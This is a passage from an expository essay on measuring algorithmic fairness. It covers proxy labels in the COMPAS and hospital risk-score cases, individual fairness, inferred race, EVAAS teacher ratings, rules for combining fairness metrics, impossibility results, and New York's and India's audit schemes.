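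The problem extends to research on other algorithms. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *It's COMPASlicated* that computer scientists commonly use ProPublica's data as a benchmark for comparing new methods with earlier ones, and that datasets of this kind can contain numerous measurement biases and errors. A method that does better on such a benchmark may only be fairer at predicting arrests.

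### Costs in place of care needs

Hospitals keep better records of illness than courts do of crime, so researchers can sometimes check a health proxy directly. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for software that selects patients for extra-care programs. They obtained the software's scores, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year, and the hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile.

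Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and 18 percent of those above the cutoff, so someone who compared selection rates might have concluded that the software favored them. Calibration on costs showed almost no bias either. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Comparing patients' health instead gave a different result. At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so any accurate prediction of costs would underestimate Black patients' needs.

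To show how large the disparity was, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from swapping patients by hand, so it doesn't show what a better algorithm would achieve. To test that, they trained three new algorithms in the same way, again without race, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each new score.

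| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The drawback for a health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients is that the selected group then accounts for less of the spending. But the three algorithms differ much less in how well they predict than in whom they select, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for many patients but corrected little of the problem. Of those enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had drawn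 patients at random from each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84 percent.

Jacobs and Wallach describe the fault as one of content. A patient's needs reflect their health, but their costs also reflect their access to care, which is not part of need. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, think that construct validity is too lenient a check for such cases because it tests whether a measure captures its construct, but not whether that construct is an ethically appropriate target. This objection works if the manufacturer says that its software predicts costs, which it does well, but not if the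 manufacturer says that the software identifies needs. Since the stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, Jacobs and Wallach can fault the measure using construct validity alone.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis, and Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a health record with few diagnoses may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of disease. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, an algorithm that predicts recorded conditions will still underestimate their needs, though probably by less than one that predicts costs.

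### Construct space and observed space

Some computer scientists describe all such cases with a distinction between construct spaces and observed spaces. A construct space contains what people would ideally know, and an observed space contains what their records provide. Each kind exists both for the information that goes into a decision and for the result that the decision is supposed to predict. For college admissions, the four spaces might contain the following:

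| | Information about the applicant | Result to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Construct space | perseverance | success in college |
| Observed space | answers to a questionnaire about perseverance | grades at the end of the first year |

Colleges would like to make fair decisions in the construct space, but their software can use only observed data, so its designers need an assumption that links the two. One assumption, "what you see is what you get," is that recording preserves people's positions relative to one another, so applicants who look similar on paper are similar. Another, "we're all equal," is that the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, although individuals vary. A college may believe this is true, or it may adopt it as a policy because it thinks applicants should not suffer for differences outside their control, such as those caused by bad schools.

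Under "we're all equal," any gap between the groups' records must come from data collection. In the arrest example, police arrested 16 people in group A and 24 in group B. Someone who accepts "what you see is what you get" will conclude that group B reoffends more, while someone who thinks the groups are equal will conclude that the police pay more attention to group B. In the example, 32 people in each group reoffended, but the auditor can't see that. The records would be the same if only 16 people in group A and 24 in group B had reoffended and police had caught all of them. True precision would then be 0.40 for group A and 0.60 for group B, and the violation of predictive parity would be real.

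People usually make one of these assumptions when they choose a parity criterion, often without stating it. Comparing error rates or precision requires trusting the recorded outcomes. Comparing selection rates makes most sense if they think the groups are equal in what matters, or that the college should treat them as equal. Individual fairness usually relies on "what you see is what you get," because treating people with similar records alike is fair only if those people really are similar. No procedure can guarantee fairness under both assumptions.

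The distinction clarifies what people have to assume, but its two assumptions are extremes. Police may miss somewhat more offenders in one group, and the groups may also differ somewhat. Fogliato and colleagues' analysis of hidden reoffenders is more useful for these intermediate cases because it shows how much distortion it would take to change a conclusion. Using a second dataset, from Pennsylvania, they built a risk score that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If police had missed just 6.9 percent of white reoffenders, this could have explained the whole discrepancy.

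### Similarity and merit

Individual fairness avoids comparing groups, but it requires a measure of how similar two people are. Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues expressed the requirement as a limit on how differently a system may treat them. For a system that selects or rejects people, let *p(x)* be the probability that it selects person *x*, and let *d(x, y)* be the distance between persons *x* and *y*, which is small when they are similar with respect to the task. Then for every pair of people,

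$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

The formula specifies everything except the distance *d*. Suppose one applicant scored 90 on a test and has two years' experience, while another scored 70 and has ten. The system selects the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If distance is the difference in test scores divided by 100, the applicants are 0.2 apart, and the system violates individual fairness. If distance is the difference in years of experience divided by 10, they are 0.8 apart, and the system satisfies it, even though it is three times as likely to select the less experienced applicant. This is because the formula limits the size of the difference in selection probability, not its direction.

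An employer could also set every distance to 1, and then any system would pass. Individual fairness therefore depends almost entirely on how distance is defined, and a company that says it satisfied the formula tells people very little unless it explains how it measured similarity.

Dwork and her colleagues accept that similarity may be hard to measure and suggest using the best available approximation "as agreed upon by society." Jacobs and Wallach object that this phrase leaves out most of the difficulty, because similarity is itself contested and comparing two people involves many aspects of their lives, some of them subjective or personal. They expect any practical measure of similarity to lack content validity. For example, society has not agreed on whether a test score obtained after years of private tuition is equivalent to the same score obtained without it. The two employers who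 added ten points to women's scores for different reasons disagree about this same question.

Matthew Joseph and his colleagues simplify the problem by comparing people on a single quality, merit. In their framework, a system should choose recipients by merit, and they acknowledge that their definition assumes "an accurate mapping from features to true quality." Jacobs and Wallach think this assumption makes merit, an essentially contested construct, look like something a person could read from an application.

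Past decisions used to measure merit are no more reliable than the employer's records of who is qualified. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* reports that St. George's Medical School used an algorithm, trained on its earlier admissions decisions, that screened out women and racial minorities. If such a school also used those decisions to measure similarity, it would rate a man and an equally able woman as very dissimilar. The algorithm could then treat them very differently and still satisfy individual fairness.

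The objection is weaker when the task is narrow. People may well agree that speed and accuracy are what matter in a typist, and a typing test measures both. But people disagree about what makes a good doctor or manager, and they may not find out for years whether they chose well. Individual fairness was meant to improve on comparing selection rates, but it mostly works where merit is easy to define.

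### Race and gender as measurements

Every parity criterion takes group membership as a known input. Jacobs and Wallach point out that race and gender are also contested constructs, which people understand differently in different cultures and periods. An auditor who compares groups has therefore already chosen some understanding of what the groups are.

Two datasets from this field define racial groups differently. Obermeyer and colleagues used the race and ethnicity that patients had reported to the hospital. They counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also named another race, and as white only if they named no other race or ethnicity. The law school data in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* classify people only as white or non-white, with 93 percent recorded as white.

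Broad categories can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a law school admits 80 percent of its qualified white applicants. It also has 100 qualified non-white applicants, 50 from each of two groups, and admits 45 from one group and 35 from the other. The true positive rate is then 80 percent for both white and non-white applicants, but the rates for the two non-white groups are 90 and 70 percent. Adebamowo and colleagues warn more generally that categories chosen for local or historical reasons can become so established in databases that users treat them as natural.

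Jacobs and Wallach recommend that people report their own race and gender, which limits harmful errors. This is sensible, but self-reports suit some purposes better than others. If an auditor wants to know whether police stop Black drivers more often, the answer depends partly on whom the police take to be Black, since officers may assume a different race from the one a driver identifies with. If the question is whether past housing discrimination left some families poorer, a family's history may matter more than self-reported or perceived race.

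Companies often have no self-reported data on group membership and may want to infer it from names, addresses or photographs. Even random errors in this inference distort comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and a system selects 80 from group A and 60 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Software assigns 20 percent of each group to the other group, regardless of whether the system selected them. The inferred group A then contains 80 real members, of whom the system selected 64, and 20 people from group B, of whom it selected 12, for a selection rate of 76 percent. The same calculation gives 64 percent for the inferred group B, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

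Mistakes that are not random can instead widen the gap. If the software put 20 people in the wrong group, all of them members of group B whom the system had selected, the selection rates would be 100 out of 120 for group A and 40 out of 80 for group B, and the gap would grow to about 33 points. This could happen if the software relied on addresses and the more successful members of group B tended to live in mostly group A neighborhoods.

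Jacobs and Wallach consider inferring people's group membership likely to cause harm even when researchers validate the inference carefully. Software that guesses someone's gender from a photograph may get it wrong, and a correct guess still creates a record of something the person may have chosen not to disclose. But without information about groups, nobody can compute a parity criterion, and a company could avoid scrutiny by never collecting that information. Asking a sample of people to volunteer it seems better than inferring it for everyone, though those who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse.

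### Whether validity has to come first

Coston and colleagues argue that an algorithm used for high-stakes decisions must at least be valid, reliable and in line with the values of the people concerned. They treat validity as a prerequisite for fairness, because it is hard to judge whether an algorithm treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. They also want designers to consider all three criteria when deciding whether to build a system at all, instead of assuming they will build it and checking it afterward.

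One suggestion is to ask designers what they would want to know from an oracle that could answer any question about the future. Call workers at a child welfare hotline, who decide which reports to investigate, might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The available records instead show things like whether anyone calls the hotline about the child again within six months. People may call about a child who is safe or fail to call about one who isn't. They are also more likely to call again about poor families and families of color, regardless of the real risk.

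The decision can also change the outcome. An investigation may lead to help that makes the child safer. If designers train an algorithm on records of such cases without accounting for the help, it will rate similar families as low-risk and advise call workers not to investigate them, so the families most likely to benefit may get no help. Using a perfect record of harm instead of the proxy would not fix this, because the designers want to know what would have happened without the investigation.

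Requiring strict validity would rule out nearly every algorithm, since no record matches its construct exactly. Coston and colleagues accept that perfect alignment is generally impossible and that the central question is the size of the mismatch. This position is more workable than calling the upper layers irrelevant. For example, an auditor who can show that a conclusion about true positive rates would hold at any plausible level of missed arrests has learned something about fairness, even though arrests are a poor measure of crime.

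*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable proxies for the true outcome better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. The test works even when nobody can observe the true outcome. One example model predicts first-year law school grades from undergraduate grades and an admissions test. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with race but only 0.22 with the grades it was supposed to predict. The model passed the test for gender but not for race, and a version trained to remove information about race did not pass for race either. Not passing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small, and a model that passes could still predict success in law school poorly.

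Designers can replace a bad proxy with a better one, as in the health case. If no better record exists, they can change which features the model uses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) examined the effect of adding increasing amounts of bias to the recorded outcomes of several datasets. The added bias harmed fairness more when other features revealed people's group membership, and removing those features could help. On the COMPAS data, where features revealed little about group membership, even the maximum amount of added bias made no significant difference. This does not show that the original arrest records are accurate, because the experiment tested only the added bias.

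Removing information can even make predictions of the true outcome more accurate. If police patrol one neighborhood heavily, knowing where people live helps a model predict arrests but may make it worse at predicting crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the patient-selection software, examining which risk factors designers should use when costs stand in for needs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) finds that models trained on biased proxies can amplify the bias, and proposes giving them features derived from an interpretable rubric instead. For a hiring system, such a rubric might list the skills the job requires. It would limit how much of the old decision-makers' prejudice the model could reproduce, but only if the rubric left out skills the job doesn't need.

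## Structure: how the components combine into a verdict

An employer with accurate records and a sensible list of components still has to combine several results into one verdict. Two employers with identical results can reach opposite verdicts if they combine those results differently. Structural validity requires an employer to combine the results in the same way that the components fit together in the construct. Messick, following Loevinger, called this structural fidelity.

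### Adding up teachers' effects

Jacobs and Wallach take their example from the Education Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, one of the programs that American school districts have used to rate teachers by changes in students' test scores. Its model of a student's score, slightly simplified, is

$$y = \mu + \sum_t w_t \tau_t.$$

Here *y* is the student's score in a subject, *μ* is the state or district average, and *τ* is the effect of teacher *t* on the student. The sum covers every current and previous teacher of the subject, and *w* is each teacher's share of that year's teaching time.

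Suppose the fourth-grade average is 60. A student's third-grade teacher had an effect of 4 points. In fourth grade the student spent three quarters of the time with a teacher whose effect is 8 and one quarter with a teacher whose effect is −4. The model gives 60 + 4 + 6 − 1 = 69.

The structural assumption is that teachers' effects add together. Jacobs and Wallach object that the relationship may be more complex for many students. For example, a good third-grade teacher alone might raise a student's fourth-grade score by 4 points, and a good fourth-grade teacher alone might do the same, but students who have both might gain 12 because the later lessons build on the earlier ones. Adding the separate effects gives only 8. The other 4 points come from the combination, but the model has to attribute them to one of the teachers or treat them as error.

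EVAAS adds a second time when it rates the teacher, summing the teacher's effects on all students and adding the average score. A teacher who raises ten students by 5 points and lowers ten others by 5 therefore gets the same rating as one who has no effect on any student. That may be the right result for a district that cares only about the total amount learned, but it is the wrong one if the district thinks a good teacher shouldn't set half the class back.

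Both problems differ from leaving something out, which is a fault of substance. Jacobs and Wallach criticize EVAAS for that too, because it assumes that test scores capture all of a teacher's effectiveness. They mention Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who got a low score from a model of this type despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. A score like hers could be wrong because the model leaves out what the reviewers saw, because it combines test scores badly, or because of chance. Adding the reviews to the model would fix only the first of these errors.

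### Totals and minimum requirements

The summed rating lets gains for some students offset losses for others. Messick discussed the same property, which he called compensatory, in a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. The psychometrician Michael Kane had set out seven assumptions that users of the test would need to justify. Messick noticed that none of them concerned the scoring structure, including whether a total score was suitable.

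Suppose the test covers four algebra skills, each marked out of 10, and students need a total of 28 to enter calculus. One student scores 7 on every skill. Another scores 10, 10, 8 and 0. Both get in, but the second student can't do one of the four skills the course depends on. A minimum of 5 for each skill would keep that student out.

Messick left open whether minimum requirements would place students better, and a school could find out by following students with uneven results through the calculus course. No comparable later outcome would show whether a system with an average fairness score of 0.76 is fair, so the choice between a total and a set of minimums has to come from the definition of fairness.

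Some definitions determine how their components combine. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen, in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, call a concept non-compensatory when a high value on one component can't offset a low value on another. They apply this to populist attitudes, which they understand as several views held together. If hostility to elites is one of those views, a person who trusts elites completely is not a populist, however strongly they hold the others, and averaging scores across the views would misclassify some people.

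### Rules for combining the parts of fairness

The hiring system lets us compare rules on the same numbers. To put the four parity criteria on a common scale, we first divide the lower group's rate by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means equality.

| Component | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.43 |
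| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

Suppose the employer counts a ratio of at least 0.8 as a pass, for single components and for the overall score. The verdict then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every component is necessary | lowest ratio is 0.43 | unfair |
| Any one component is sufficient | highest ratio is 1 | fair |
| Two of the four are enough | two pass | fair |
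| Three of the four are enough | two pass | unfair |
| Components trade off with equal weights | mean is 0.76 | unfair |
| The same, but the true positive rate counts double | weighted mean is 0.81 | fair |

Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, describe several of these structures in the concepts and theories of political science. A classical definition of a concept lists parts that are each necessary and together sufficient, joined by a logical AND. For example, democracy might require free elections AND civil liberties AND broad suffrage. When the parts come in degrees, AND means taking the lowest score, so the result can't be high if any part is low.

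Rules that join the parts by OR suit cases in which several means serve the same end. Goertz and Mahoney's example is American nuclear deterrence, which relies on aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines. If an attack destroyed one or two of these, the rest could still strike back. In a definition of fairness, a right to send new information and a right to a fresh decision by a human could be substitutes, since either might get a mistake corrected. Equal selection rates and equal precision, however, serve different ends. An employer could equalize selection rates by hiring randomly from group B, and an OR rule would count the result as fair.

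Family resemblance, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, lies between these extremes. Members of a family may resemble one another without all sharing any one trait, and a case likewise belongs to a concept if it has enough of the traits. For a rule such as "two of four", Goertz and Mahoney score each trait that is present as 0.5, add the scores and cap the total at 1. The hiring system passes two tests, so it scores 1 and is fully fair. A system that passed only one would score 0.5 and would not be fully fair. Someone who adopts this structure for fairness must accept that no component is essential, so a system that refused every appeal could be fully fair if it did well enough on the other components.

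A weighted average requires deciding how much gain in one component offsets a loss in another. Under equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in the ratio of false positive rates exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 in the ratio of selection rates. The employer is about 0.17 short of a passing total and may make up the difference on whichever components are easiest to improve. This seems reasonable when the components are all matters of degree and all affect the same people, but less so if the employer could make up for not hearing appeals by improving its ratio of selection rates.

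Strict priority avoids exchange rates by ranking the components. Rawls ordered his principles of justice this way, so that no gain under a lower principle justifies a violation of a higher one. Suppose an employer ranks true positive rates first and compares the hiring system with the lottery from the discussion of accuracy, in which all 200 applicants have the same chance. Both have a ratio of 1, so the next component decides between them. If that is precision, the hiring system wins by 1 to 0.60, and if it is selection rates, the lottery wins by the same margin. The rule is harsh when there is no tie, because a difference of 0.001 in the top component outweighs any difference below it. An employer can soften this by moving to the next component once the top one is good enough.

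Goertz and Mahoney also allow mixtures, in which one part is necessary and any of several others completes the concept. A mixture seems closest to how people talk about a fair decision. Many would accept some inequality in one error rate for more equality in another, but few would accept false information about an applicant in return for better statistics. The definition could therefore require correct information and a chance to contest the decision, and let the statistical components trade off. The list of components alone doesn't determine this structure. As Munck, Møller and Skaaning explain in *Conceptualization and Measurement*, a list of attributes gives an incomplete account of a concept, because the concept's meaning may lie partly in how the attributes relate. Munda, in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, goes further and holds that a composite indicator is defined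 by the properties of its aggregation rule.

### Counting one component twice

Suppose a consultant advises the employer to be more thorough and add the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects. It is 10/50 in group A and 6/30 in group B, or 0.20 in both, so its ratio is 1. The mean of the five ratios is

$$\frac{0.60 + 1 + 0.43 + 1 + 1}{5} \approx 0.81.$$

The system now passes, although the employer has not changed it or learned anything new about it. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, since the system either selects a qualified applicant or rejects them. Including both gives the true positive rate double weight, so the result matches the last row of the table of rules. An employer who openly doubled that weight would have to defend the decision, but may look more careful for adding a fifth metric.

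Goertz (2020), in *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, asks that a definition be complete and nonredundant. Redundancy is easier to overlook than an omission because every item belongs to the construct, so a reviewer who checks the items one by one will approve them all. Munck and colleagues therefore require that attributes at the same level not overlap in meaning. Redundancy doesn't affect a rule that takes the lowest ratio, because repeating a component can't change the minimum.

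Munck and the political scientist Jay Verkuilen had earlier distinguished redundancy from conflation, which means putting a component under the wrong heading. Headings affect the result if an index averages within them before averaging across them. With selection rates under "outcomes" and the other three components under "errors", the hiring system scores 0.60 and 0.81, for an overall score of 0.70. If someone moves selection rates to "errors" and drops the "outcomes" heading, the score returns to 0.76, because selection rates now count for a quarter of the total instead of half.

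How a component is framed can affect the verdict as much as whether it is included. The employer could report the share of unqualified applicants whom the system rejects, called the true negative rate, instead of the share whom it selects. The true negative rate is 0.80 in group A (40/50) and 0.91 in group B (64/70). The ratio is 0.88, which passes, while the ratio of false positive rates was 0.43. Both ratios describe the same decisions about the same 120 people. Using the true negative rate raises the mean to 0.87, the minimum to 0.60, and the number of passes to three. The gap between the groups is about 11 percentage points under either framing, so an index built on differences would not change. Anyone who builds an index on ratios therefore needs a reason for counting errors rather than correct decisions, or the reverse.

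A component that the employer leaves out also receives an implicit score. If an auditor can't assess respect and omits it from an average, the result is the same as if respect had scored the average of the other components. Under a minimum rule, omitting respect amounts to assuming that it isn't the weakest component. The assumption is more open in EVAAS, which is documented as treating every teacher as average until the evidence moves the rating up or down.

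All these reversals depend on a cutoff of 0.8, and the difference between 0.76 and 0.81 is small. Munck and colleagues criticize researchers who build a scale for democracy and then choose a point on it as the border with non-democracy, usually with little reference to the concept. They prefer to start with the qualitative distinction and add degrees afterward. For hiring, that would mean deciding what kind of inequality makes a system unfair before computing a score.

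### Criteria that cannot all be met

A system often can't satisfy all the parity criteria, because they are linked by arithmetic. A definition that makes every component necessary is therefore often impossible to meet, even though it looks safest because it is the most demanding.

Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, and write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for precision (from "positive predictive value"). In a group of *N* people, the system selects *TPR × p × N* who are qualified. Precision is the qualified share of everyone selected, so for each qualified person selected there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. The number of false positives is therefore

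$$\text{TPR} \times pN \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the formula that Chouldechova used in 2017:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

In group A, *p* is 0.5, and the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, *p* is 0.3, and the rate is 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086. The last two factors are the same for both groups because the system has the same precision and true positive rate in each. The whole gap in false positive rates therefore comes from *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that a member of the group is qualified. The ratio of 0.43 in the scoring table is 3/7 divided by 1.

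Equal precision and true positive rates also fix the ratio of selection rates. The share of a group selected is *p* × TPR/PPV, so the ratio must be 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. The employer therefore could not have raised either of the system's two low scores without giving up some equality in precision or true positive rates.

If a definition requires exactly equal precision and error rates across two groups, a system can meet it in two ways. Either the same share of each group is qualified, or the system selects no unqualified people, which makes both false positive rates zero. In the second case, the system may still miss qualified people, as long as it misses the same share of them in each group. If the definition also requires equal selection rates, then only a system that selects nobody can meet it when the groups differ in the share who are qualified.

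Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores that express degrees of risk. They required calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups among people who don't. A score can meet all three requirements only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or its predictions are perfect. They also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three only if the rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

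A luck egalitarian who blames the difference on bad schools could accept this result, but an employer gets little guidance from a definition that every available system fails. Widening the definition to include what happens after the decision may make the conflict less serious, but it doesn't change the arithmetic behind it.

Approximate equality is easier to satisfy than the theorems may suggest. Suppose the employer has ten more jobs and lowers its cutoff score for group B, and two of the next ten applicants are qualified. It now selects 40 people from group B, 26 of them qualified. For groups A and B respectively, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, the true positive rates 0.80 and 0.87, the false positive rates both 0.20, and precision 0.80 and 0.65. On each measure, the lower value is at least 0.8 times the higher. A definition that requires all four measures to be equal within this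 tolerance can therefore be satisfied here, even though 50 members of group A are qualified and only 30 of group B. It might not be if the groups differed more or the tolerance were tighter.

The separate cutoff has drawbacks that none of the four ratios measures. An applicant from group A could lose to one from group B with a lower score, which violates individual fairness if the scores are accurate. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. Messick wanted psychologists to keep such adjustments separate from the valid assessment of what the test measures, because an adjustment made for its social effects changes what the score means.

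The three systems also make it easy to see what a rule for combining components does to a ranking:

| | Hiring system | Lottery | Lower cutoff for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The lottery ranks first under the mean, the lower cutoff under the minimum, and the original hiring system under strict priority for precision. Elections have the same problem, since the same ballots can produce different winners under different counting methods, and Munda draws on voting theory for this reason. An employer that tried several rules could pick whichever favored its own product, so it should choose the rule before seeing the scores.

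### Effects of a construct and parts of a construct

Redundancy is a fault in a definition, but Goertz points out that it is good among indicators of a single dimension. The psychometricians Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox explained the difference in 1991 by the direction of causation between an indicator and what it measures.

*Reflective* indicators are effects of the construct. A person's height influences every reading of a tape measure, and Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error:

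$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n.$$

If the errors are small and unbiased, more readings give a better average, and losing one reading does little harm. *Being Inconsistent About Consistency* places questionnaires on anxiety and depression in this category, because the answers reflect an underlying condition. Munck and colleagues cite an index of modernization that combines nine indicators, including school enrollment, life expectancy and televisions per person. These indicators rise and fall together closely enough to be partly interchangeable.

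*Formative* indicators are parts that make up the construct. Munck and colleagues use the example of representative government, which consists of competitive elections and broad suffrage. Many countries today let every adult vote but allow little competition, and many in the past had real competition among a small electorate. An index that omits either part measures something else. Socioeconomic status is also mostly formative, since an inheritance raises a person's status rather than resulting from it.

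The same observations can serve as reflective indicators or as components of a definition. A manager's prejudice against group B may cause low selection rates, curt rejection letters and refusals to hear appeals. An auditor who wants to detect prejudice can treat all three as reflective indicators, and if the letters are missing, the other two may be enough. But if fair hiring is defined as a combination of outcomes, respect and appeals, the auditor needs the letters to assess respect, because the other records can't replace them. An employer without any prejudice may also fail to meet this definition, for example by feeding postcodes into a formula that selects few applicants from group B and offering no appeals.

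A fairness index is usually formative, because components such as equal rates or a right to appeal are supposed to be part of what makes a system fair. The components therefore don't have to agree, and one that disagrees with the rest should stay in if it belongs to the definition. Jacobs and Wallach's demand for structural validity matters more here than it does for height, because the right weights can't be found from the data.

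Treating the components as reflective would not justify the extra metric. Repeated measurements help because their errors are at least partly independent. The false negative rate comes from the same records as the true positive rate, so if the employer has wrongly marked ten applicants as unqualified, both rates will be off by the same amount.

### Whether anyone measures fairness at all

Formative indices look suspect on a strict view of measurement. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. A thermometer meets this condition when a change in temperature moves the mercury, but a fairness score does not seem to meet it. The hiring system's score of 0.76 comes from 200 decisions and a formula, and it would be odd to say that the system's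 fairness also caused it. If unequal rates are part of what makes a system unfair, the unfairness can't also be their cause. On this view, nobody has measured fairness, so there is no measurement whose content validity could be assessed.

Defining fairness as whatever the formula computes would avoid the objection, but it would eliminate content validity more thoroughly than the objection does. If fairness were the mean of four ratios, the mean could not leave anything out, and adding the false negative rate would not be an error, because it would define a new kind of fairness. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes the corresponding position in psychology, operationalism, which makes a concept synonymous with the operations that measure it, so that intelligence means a score on a particular intelligence test.

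A better reply separates the components from the index. The software's tendency to select qualified members of each group at some rate exists whether or not anyone checks it, and it causes the counts in the employer's files. The same is true of a tendency to detain people who would not reoffend. An auditor who estimates such tendencies is measuring in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, and can get them wrong, for example because of small samples or bad records. Combining the estimates into a verdict on fairness is a further step, in which the auditor applies a definition.

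Borsboom and colleagues' objection then becomes partly a dispute about the word "measure". Few people object to discussing whether a price index contains the right goods with the right weights, even though no single attribute called the price level causes the price of bread. Jacobs and Wallach allow for this by distinguishing measurements that represent an attribute of an object, such as its length, from pragmatic ones that capture aspects of a phenomenon for a purpose. They place socioeconomic status in the second group. A fairness index can match or fail to match a stated definition even if it is only a summary.

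The objection still has some force against the way people report such numbers. An auditor arrives at a score of 0.76 by choosing components, a scale and weights and applying them to records of decisions about applicants. Another auditor could reasonably choose differently, but the score looks like a measurement of a quantity of fairness already in the system. Publishing the components alongside the index would let readers combine them by their own rule.

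### Scoring schemes in official use

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses only one component and so avoids most of these choices. Employers that rely on automated tools for certain hiring and promotion decisions must have an independent auditor compute *impact ratios* and must publish a summary. For a tool that selects people, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Group B's impact ratio in the hiring example is 0.60. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

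The law requires disclosure but sets no passing score, which leaves the verdict to the reader. This structure is defensible for a contested construct. The law's content is weaker because selection rates are the only component, so the lottery would get a perfect score of 1.

The law does address one form of compensation by requiring auditors to report ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose 100 men and 100 women from each of groups A and B apply, and the tool selects 60 men and 40 women from A, and 40 men and 60 women from B. Men, women, group A and group B all have a selection rate of 50 percent, so every simple ratio is 1. But women in group A have a rate of 40 percent, and the highest rate for any combination is 60 percent, so their ratio is 0.67. In the simple ratios, high rates for one part of a group cancel low rates for another, much as EVAAS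 lets a teacher's benefit to some students cancel the harm to others.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, took the opposite approach in a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, also published in 2023. It combines fairness metrics into a bias index for each protected attribute, such as gender, and then into an overall fairness score. Buyers can compare two products more easily with a single score than with a list of separate ratios. But a single score needs rules for everything that New York's scheme leaves open, including which metrics to use, whether they overlap, and whether a good result for gender can offset a bad one for caste. If the scheme averages its metrics, a developer could improve a rating by adding a metric that repeats a good result already counted, as the consultant did with the false negative rate.

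## How the two parts are tested: panels and patterns in data

New York's law and the Indian standard set the components of fairness by official decision, but researchers who build questionnaires usually have to test their choices. They test substance by asking a panel of judges which items belong to the construct, and they test structure by collecting scores and checking which ones rise and fall together.

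### A panel study, step by step

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the best-known panel method in 1975. By then, civil rights laws and a few court cases had spread content validation from school tests to hiring tests, according to *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012). Lawshe feared that unless professionals agreed on what counted as evidence, the courts would decide for them.

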